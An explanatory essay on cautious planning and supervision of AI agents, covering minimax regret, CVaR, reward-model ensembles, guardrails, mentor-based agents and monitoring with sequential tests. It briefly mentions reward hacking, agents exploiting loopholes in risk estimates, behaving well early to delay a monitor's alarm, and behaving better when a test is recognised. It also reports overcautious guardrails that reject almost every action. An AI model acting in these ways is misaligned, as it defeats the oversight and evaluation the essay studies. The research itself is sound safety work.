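- The starting state is worth zero under every hypothesis. The robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- The average features of the training behaviour are worth zero. The robot then tends to repeat what worked in training.
- Each total is measured against a summary of what all possible trajectories would earn under the same weights.

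The training reference worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the test and training maps, which meant a familiar kind of route was usually still available. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation. The reference therefore acts as a default behaviour.

### Minimax regret

Regret does not require a common zero. The regret of a policy under a hypothesis is the best return any policy could get under that hypothesis, minus the policy's own return. Adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis changes both terms equally, so the constant cancels. In the table, X has a regret of 0 under A and 1 under B, while Y has a regret of 2 under A and 0 under B. An agent that minimises its maximum regret therefore picks X before and after the change.

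Regret needs the scores under each hypothesis to be on a common scale. If we multiply all scores under B by ten, the regret of X rises to 10, and the agent switches to Y. A hypothesis stated in large units can therefore dominate a decision based on regret.

Regan and Boutilier applied this criterion to MDPs with uncertain rewards. They explain that splitting the calculation into separate steps gives the adversary too much power. Suppose the agent's policy visits a state at step 1, the best alternative policy visits it at step 2, and the state has an unknown reward from 0 to 10. Without discounting, this reward cancels when the two policies' returns are compared. An adversary who chooses afresh at each step can set it to 0 for the agent and 10 for the alternative, which adds 10 to the calculated regret. This can happen even if each reward varies independently within its own range. Such a set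 is rectangular, so the worst-case return is the same per step, per episode and per policy, but the regret is not.

Granularity also affects regret in the two-step plan. Suppose the agent may take or skip each step but may not randomise. Under either hypothesis, the best choice is to take only the good step, which earns 10. Carrying out the whole plan earns 6, so its regret is 4. If the agent evaluates each step separately, taking a step has a worst-case regret of 4 and skipping it has a worst-case regret of 10. The agent therefore takes both steps and calculates a total regret of 8, twice the true figure. An agent that maximised its worst-case reward at each step would instead skip both.

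With a short list of hypotheses, minimising regret is no harder than maximising the worst-case return. The agent computes the best return Vₖ for each hypothesis, then solves the earlier linear program with a new objective, minimising δ subject to Vₖ − Σ μ(s, a) rₖ(s, a) ≤ δ for every k. The problem gets harder when the set of hypotheses is large. The maximum regret always occurs at a corner of the set, and if 50 rewards each have their own range, there are 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. To find the worst-case return, we only need the corner where every reward is lowest. Xu and Mannor (2009) prove in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that the minimax regret problem is NP-hard in general.

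Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners. Their method works as follows:

1. It finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of reward functions, each paired with its best policy.
2. It searches for the reward function under which this policy has the most regret.
3. It adds that function to the list and repeats, until the search finds nothing worse.

The search is slow, so the exact method suits only small MDPs. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

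They used the result to choose questions to ask a person, each of the form "is the reward for this state and action at least b?" In 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, the agent reached zero maximum regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. The total width of the ranges was then still 67.8% of the original, so the agent could find an optimal policy without resolving most of its uncertainty. In a task of allocating computers to servers, with 900 state-action pairs, questions chosen by regret covered about 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% for questions chosen by worst-case return. Except at the very start, the regret method's policies in the random MDPs also had higher worst-case returns than policies designed to maximise worst-case return, because its questions were more useful.

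Researchers return to smaller units when problems are large. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, allowed transitions as well as rewards to be uncertain. One of their substitutes for regret adds up the gap at each step between the best immediate reward and the reward of the chosen action. Another measures the regret that would remain if the agent could improve its policy at a single time step. On an inventory task and a disaster-rescue task, optimising these substitutes gave lower regret than approximating the true objective directly. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses dynamic programming if the uncertainties are independent and otherwise plans over blocks of several steps.

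Another option is to prepare several policies in advance. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider cases where the true MDP is revealed just before the agent starts. A rescue team, for example, may have to train for its plans before it arrives and learns which roads are blocked. In the choice between two actions, preparing two policies instead of one reduces the maximum regret from at least 1/2 to zero. Across all their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. Finding the best set of deterministic policies is NP-hard, even when the set contains only one policy.

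### The worst few hypotheses

Taking the single worst hypothesis gives a lot of influence to whoever draws up the list. One absurd reward function that assigns −1,000 to a plan is enough to veto it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, soften the rule with CVaR. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, usually inferred from demonstrations, and maximises

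λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return under the worst fraction α of hypotheses)

The return under each hypothesis is an average over trajectories, so this is pessimism at the policy level. The CVaR covers doubt about the objective, not bad luck during an episode. Suppose one plan returns 10 under 99 of 100 equally likely hypotheses and −50 under the last one, while a safe plan always returns 5. The risky plan's average over the worst n hypotheses is 10 − 60/n. With λ = 0, the agent picks the safe plan if it averages over less than the worst 12% of hypotheses, and the risky plan if it averages over more. Taking the minimum over all hypotheses would rule out the risky plan.

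BROIL is also a linear program, with the same constraints on visits and one extra variable for the CVaR threshold. It solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to tasks with continuous states and unknown dynamics, where the linear program cannot be used.

In one test, the agent decides when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Replacement is expensive, while neglect has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and looked at the worst 1%, or 20 of them. The agent never replaced anything when it optimized only the average return. When it optimized only for the worst 1%, it always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of middle-aged ones. Giving weight to both objectives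 lowered the average return slightly and greatly improved the worst cases.

In another test, the reference point changes BROIL's behaviour. A demonstrator in a gridworld keeps to white squares, which leaves the cost of red squares unclear. BROIL can maximise either the return itself or the gain over the demonstrator. With λ = 0, the version that maximises the gain avoids red completely, because the demonstrator never stepped there and any hidden cost would count as a loss. The version that maximises the return cuts through one red square, because white squares may be costly too and a long detour crosses many of them. Both versions did better than an earlier worst-case method and a method that ignored risk, though Brown and colleagues built this gridworld to bring out BROIL's advantages.

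The right amount of caution depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Brown and colleagues compare a car that sees a strange object on the road with a vacuum robot that sees a strange pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the robot can carry on. But even a car that considered only the worst cases might never merge onto a busy motorway.

### Reward models for language models

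Developers often train language models against a learned reward model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that the usual methods treat the estimated reward as exact, which lets the optimiser exploit errors in the estimate. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation or reward hacking.

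A common defence is to train several reward models and lower the score of any response on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the main variants are special cases of one formula. The cautious score of a response is

−β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

where E is the average over the reward models' scores r. This is the entropic risk measure, applied here to disagreement about the reward. A large β gives the plain average and a very small β gives the lowest score. For normally distributed scores, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

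Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and the other two give it 0:

| Score | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The formula | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Average minus variance/2β | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty lowers the response's score below the lowest that any reward model gave it. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the ensemble can produce a score that low. Still, they recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles, where the finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. They also cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging if the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors. The paper derives the formula without testing it on a language model, so it doesn't show how much reward hacking the recommended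 setting would prevent.

All of these scores apply to one response at a time. So does the method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), which draws several responses and returns the one with the highest lower confidence bound. Its loss shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the amount of data. The alternative is a lower bound on the policy's average reward over all prompts. The two can disagree, as in this example with two equally common kinds of prompt:

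| Style of answer | Reward model | Coding questions | Personal advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Blunt | 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Neutral | Either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent takes the lowest score for each response, the blunt style is worth 0.3, and the agent chooses the neutral style. If it takes the lowest average for the whole policy, the blunt style is worth 0.6, and the agent chooses that instead. The policy-level choice is right if one of the reward models is correct on every response. If each model is correct only where it gives the low score, the blunt style's true value is 0.3. Two networks trained on similar data can easily share errors in this way, so having an ensemble is not enough to justify the higher bound.

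Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, provide such grounds for rewards that are linear in d known features and learned from n human comparisons. Like Li and colleagues, they score a policy by its lowest average reward over a set that very probably contains the true weights. When the data cover the best policy well enough, the loss from pessimism is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), with probability 1 − δ. In some problems that meet the same condition, an agent that plans with the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) presents a practical method whose penalty during training is equivalent, for linear rewards, to planning for the worst reward in such a set.

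Comparisons again leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change people's predicted choices. Two reward models can therefore agree on every preference and still differ by an arbitrary amount on a prompt. If the difference is large enough, the lowest score for that prompt always comes from the same model, and the ensemble does no better than that model alone. Designers can prevent this by measuring each score relative to that of a reference response to the same prompt.

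Zhu and colleagues also extend their bound to tasks with many steps, where people compare whole trajectories. These comparisons provide evidence about a trajectory's total reward but little about how that total divides among the steps. In the two-step plan, comparing the whole plan with doing nothing could not distinguish hypothesis A from hypothesis B, but the agent doesn't need to distinguish them because both give the plan the same total. Pessimism per step would still penalise the agent for this uncertainty. If people judge whole trajectories, it therefore makes sense to take the worst case over whole trajectories or policies too.

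### When a gain may offset a loss

The argument for accepting the two-step plan is that a gain of 10 follows the loss of 4, which assumes that the agent finishes. If something interrupts the plan after step 1 with probability q, its expected value under hypothesis B is −4 + 10(1 − q), or 6 − 10q. The plan is still better than doing nothing as long as q is below 60%. But an interrupted episode ends at −4, and an agent that someone may switch off at any moment should not count on later steps to make up for earlier losses.

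The offset also assumes that the gain and the loss go to the same person, or that the person who gains can compensate the one who loses. Suppose step 1 affects Ann and step 2 affects Ben. Under each hypothesis one of them gains 10 and the other loses 4, so one is worse off even though the total is 6. If the amounts are money, Ann and Ben can agree in advance that the winner will pay the loser 7, which leaves each with 3. If the loss is an injury, there may be no payment that makes up for it. The blunt language model raises the same issue, since under either reward model half of its users get answers worth only 0.3.

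Refusing every step with a possible loss protects Ann and Ben, but it does not distinguish two losses to the same person from losses to two people. A more precise remedy is to keep a separate reward for each person and add constraints to the linear program that keep each person's average return above a floor under every hypothesis. For 20 hypotheses and 50 people, this adds 1,000 constraints, and the problem remains linear. Because the floor limits only averages, it could still allow a coin toss that ruins Ann half of the time.

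Limiting an average is the wrong way to prevent irreversible harm. If the −4 in the plan stood for a death, the designer would want to rule out that step whenever any hypothesis consistent with the evidence predicted the death, regardless of the next step's reward. This safety constraint applies to each step, but it still lets the agent offset ordinary losses with gains over the episode or policy.

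Regret is a poor guide in such cases. Suppose an action is worth 100 under one hypothesis and −40 under the other, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting has a maximum regret of 40 and doing nothing has one of 100, so an agent that minimises maximum regret and can't randomise will act. This may be sensible for an investment an investor can afford to lose. If the −40 is permanent damage to a river, the possible gain of 100 doesn't justify risking it. Regret treats a missed benefit and an inflicted harm alike because it has no zero point, which here is the value of leaving the river alone.

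## Judging an agent's actions one by one or over a whole task

An agent that plans cautiously can still be wrong about the world or its objective, so designers often add a supervisor, a person or program that can stop it. The supervisor can block a single action, halt a task once enough evidence has built up, or refuse to deploy the policy. Even if the error rate per action is low, the chance of at least one error can be high over a task with many actions.

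### A bound on the harm from one action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If only that member predicts a danger, averaging the committee's predictions can hide it. Using the highest prediction avoids this, because it is always at least as high as the right member's.

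Some theory will call almost any action harmful, so the guardrail has to ignore implausible theories. It works as follows:

1. It ranks the theories by posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data so far.
2. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. It finds the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory gives to the proposed action.
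4. It rejects the action if this figure is above a threshold C.

Because the data come from the true theory, the chance that its probability ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times that starting value, the true theory stays on the list throughout the task with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the figure in step 3 is an upper bound on the true chance of harm for every action at every step. For example, if the true theory's probability starts at 1% and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.0005.

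The proof allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, but it requires a countable set of theories that includes the true one with a positive starting probability.

The harm that the bound permits grows with the length of the task, even though the chance that the bound fails does not. Bengio and colleagues note that if each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm over the whole task is about 93%.

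Their experiment shows this effect. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent chose among ten arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm had ten visible yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. Any reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the episode, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. A guardrail that used the true list allowed almost no explosions when C was small enough, but many when C was 0.1. Better knowledge would not have helped, because setting C to 0.1 allowed too much risk over 25 steps.

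The guardrail that had to infer the list could be overcautious. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low, while at values close to 1 it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories.

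The guardrail is overcautious partly because it chooses the worst theory separately for each action. Suppose there are ten equally plausible theories and ten actions, and each theory predicts a 10% chance of harm from a different action and none from the rest. The guardrail's bound is then 10% for every action. Combining these bounds as if they were independent gives a 65% chance of harm for the whole plan, although it is only 10% under every theory.

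Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem because some simple theories that wrongly predict harm from harmless actions may remain consistent with the data, however much is collected. They also warn that an agent could learn to find loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, put the caution inside the agent and apply it to the whole future. Their idealised agent does the following at each step:

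1. It keeps the most probable world models until they cover a fraction β of its beliefs.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over these models.
3. It draws a world model and a model of its mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

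Nobody has to define harm for this agent. Take any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

the agent never causes the event for the first time, though the mentor may. Here w is the starting probability of the true world model. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards, and c is the ratio of its starting probability to w.

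Until the event happens, no data can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the second model, under which any action that triggers the event is worth nothing. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. The second model makes the agent cautious here, although a hypothesis of almost the same form, normal until something new happens, gave the agent a loophole when its trusted policy was a Bayesian imitator.

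The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is 1% and the event takes ten extra bits to describe, c is about 0.001, and a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor choose the actions at first can lower the required β, because it gives the agent evidence for the true model before it acts alone.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They give no bound on how long this takes, and running the agent takes too much computation except with very simple model classes. The theorem also applies to good events that have never happened before, so the agent may avoid those too.

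Another example shows what the theorem does not prevent. A mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. However high β is, the agent learns to pick heads more often. An observer choosing between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads eventually becomes 99% sure that the coin is not fair, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. For β close to 1, the theorem still holds because the mentor usually makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. The theorem limits who takes the last step, but it allows the agent to contribute to a gradual change over many earlier steps.

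### Asking for help when the chances multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only goal is to avoid irreparable harm. If μₜ is the chance of getting through step t safely, given that nothing has gone wrong before, then the chance of getting through all T steps safely is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Standard guarantees for learning agents only ensure that the average loss per step shrinks, which is too weak when a single mistake can be catastrophic. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is right 99% of the time. If each mistake has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over all 10,000 steps.

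Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and asking the mentor in one section reveals nothing about the others.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent has asked in only a few sections. It guesses wrong about half the time. In one version of the construction, a wrong guess has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 0.0025% on average. After 500,000 wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe is about one in 270,000. A guardrail that limits the chance of catastrophe to 0.01% per action would have allowed all these guesses.

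The agent can do better under two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that standard methods can learn, and an action that the mentor recommends in one situation must be almost as safe in similar ones. The agent then follows a standard learning method, but asks for help if the mentor has not recommended its chosen action in a similar enough situation. Learning makes the agent's mistakes rare, and each one carries little risk because the mentor recommended the same action in a similar situation.

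With n numbers describing each situation, the gap between the mentor's chance of safety and the agent's shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to logarithms. The number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are the figures for a million steps:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions to the mentor | Gap in the chance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
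| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

The agent therefore becomes self-sufficient in theory, but with ten numbers it still asks for help on most steps, and the bound on the gap is too large to be useful.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to agents that must also earn reward in MDPs with irreversible actions. They compare the agent's reward with what a mentor would earn starting from the same initial state. Cohen and Hutter instead compare it with what the mentor would earn from the agent's current state, so an agent that had already ruined its prospects could still meet their standard.

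### False alarms over a long task

A supervisor that cannot calculate the chance of harm usually relies on a score for how suspicious each action looks. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of 200 actions is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

In 1,000 such tasks, a person would have to review about 2,000 false alarms, which would take about 333 hours at ten minutes each. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out that repeated false warnings also make people less willing to respond to later ones.

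To keep the false alarm rate for the whole task at 1%, the supervisor has to reduce the rate per action to about 0.005%, which makes it miss more harmful actions. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful action raises the score by 3. The supervisor then catches 75% of harmful actions at a false alarm rate of 1% per action, but 19% at a rate of 0.005%.

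As with chances of failure, the true rate for a task depends on how the errors are related, so the supervisor has to measure it on whole tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats the unit for counting alarms, such as a request or a trajectory, as part of any claim about a monitor's performance.

### Pooling weak evidence

A sequential test combines the scores as they arrive and stays valid however often the supervisor checks it. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary significance tests lack this property, because checking the result repeatedly and stopping once it looks significant increases the chance of a false discovery.

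For example, suppose a weak detector flags 10% of actions in good tasks and 30% in bad ones, with each flag independent of the others. The test starts with a number M equal to 1. A flag is three times as likely in a bad task, so each flag multiplies M by 3. Each action without a flag multiplies M by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The supervisor stops the task if M reaches 100.

In a good task, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so the average of M stays at 1, like a gambler's average wealth in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, since stopping there would otherwise give an expected profit. This result, Ville's inequality, limits false alarms to 1% of good tasks, however long they last. The same kind of argument explains why the true theory stays on the guardrail's list and supports Cohen and Hutter's theorem.

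In a bad task, M reaches 100 after about 30 actions on average. No single flag is convincing, but 13 in the first 50 actions are enough, where a good task would average five.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language-model agents whose trajectories end in a right or wrong answer. Another program scores the trajectory after each action. Nobody knows the exact probabilities of these scores, so E-valuator estimates the ratio from labelled trajectories. It then uses a separate set of successful trajectories to find a threshold that the ratio rarely exceeds at any step. Holding false alarms to 1% of trajectories with 95% confidence requires at least 299 successful trajectories.

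On one question-answering dataset, with false alarms limited to 40% of trajectories, E-valuator stopped 78% of the failing trajectories and 31% of the successful ones. A threshold on single scores, calibrated to the same limit, stopped 36% of the failing trajectories and 12% of the successful ones. Few people supervising long tasks could accept so many false alarms.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) got better results with single scores in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first score below a fixed threshold, but they choose the threshold to limit false alarms over the whole sequence. On mathematics problems, it caught wrong answers about as well as E-valuator and raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through. This measure of delay includes only the sequences that a monitor catches, so it favours monitors that catch only obvious cases.

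The quality of the scores may explain much of the difference. The single threshold caught the most harmful outputs when the scores came from a model fine-tuned to detect harm as text appears, while a version of E-valuator caught the most when a general-purpose safety model scored conversations. Pooling scores probably helps most when no single score is convincing on its own.

A judge can see more of a task and still combine the evidence poorly. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language model that judged actions without context caught 52.6% of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe ones. With three steps of context, it caught 57.9% and wrongly flagged 47.1%. A statistical model of how trajectories develop caught 94.7% and wrongly flagged 11.8%. The percentages imply only 38 unsafe trajectories and 34 safe ones, so the small effect of context may be chance, but the statistical model's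 advantage is too large to dismiss.

Sequential tests can respond too late to a single irreversible act. In the example with flags, it takes at least five flags for M to reach 100, so the test can't raise an alarm before the fifth action. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database in one action, the test can't stop it.

Good behaviour also delays later alarms. After 100 normal actions, M is typically about 1/100,000, and if the agent then turns bad, an alarm takes about 105 more actions instead of 30. An opponent who knows the rule could exploit this by behaving well at first. To limit the delay, the supervisor can run 200 tests, one starting at each action, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 100. The false-alarm limit is still 1%, and the delay is at most about 64 actions on average, if enough of the task remains.

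### Testing a policy before deployment

Refusing to deploy a policy prevents all the harm it would do, but the supervisor needs evidence about the policy as a whole. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 299 independent trials without harm are enough to keep the chance of approving a policy with a 1% harm rate below 5%. E-valuator requires the same number because both calculations rely on 0.99²⁹⁹ being just under 0.05. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 0.5% takes more evidence, since 458 harmless trials shift the odds by only a factor of ten.

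The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate being ruled out. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million trials. A policy that passes 299 trials could still have a harm rate just under 1%, and so cause harm in nearly 100 of its next 10,000 tasks. The calculation assumes that trials resemble real use. That assumption fails if the agent can recognise a test and behave better in it.

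### Limits at two levels

The costs of the different checks can be compared for 1,000 harmless tasks of 200 actions each, using the examples above:

| Check | False alarms to review | When it can stop harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each action, 1% false alarms per action | About 2,000 | Before the action, catching 75% of harmful ones |
| Each action, 1% false alarms per task | About 10 | Before the action, catching 19% of harmful ones |
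| Sequential test, 1% false alarms per task | At most about 10 | After about 30 actions in a bad task |
| Whole policy | None during use | Before the first task, after hundreds of trials or more |

Checking each action can stop an irreversible act, but it misses risks that are small at each step and large in total. A sequential test can find a pattern of small signs, but not in time to prevent sudden damage, so a supervisor that faces both dangers needs both checks.

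The supervisor can combine checks on single actions with a sequential test by dividing the allowed false alarm rate between them, much as planners divide a chance of failure among the steps of a route. Suppose only five of the 200 actions are irreversible. The supervisor gives half of the 1% allowance to checks on those five actions, which is 0.1% for each, and the other half to the sequential test. The checks then catch 46% of harmful irreversible actions instead of 19%. The sequential test's alarm level rises from 100 to 200, which delays its alarm by only four or five actions.

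The same reasoning applies to the harm a supervisor permits. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail for an AI system that only makes predictions. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer. A separate limit applies to the total increase from using the predictor. If 100 predictions each raised the log-odds by 0.05 on top of the last, the odds of harm would grow by a factor of about 150.

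They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that exceeds the overall limit despite the guardrail. The theorem does not cover misuse or honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power. It also measures harm by what can be foreseen from the available data, so a danger the data do not reveal could escape both limits.

The supervisor can instead ask a person to approve each of the few irreversible actions. This avoids relying on the score, but the person may still miss a danger, and the agent has to wait for each answer. With five irreversible actions per task, 1,000 tasks require 5,000 approvals, more than the 2,000 false alarms from checking every action at the 1% rate. Approving each one is practical only if irreversible actions are rare or a mistake would be very damaging.
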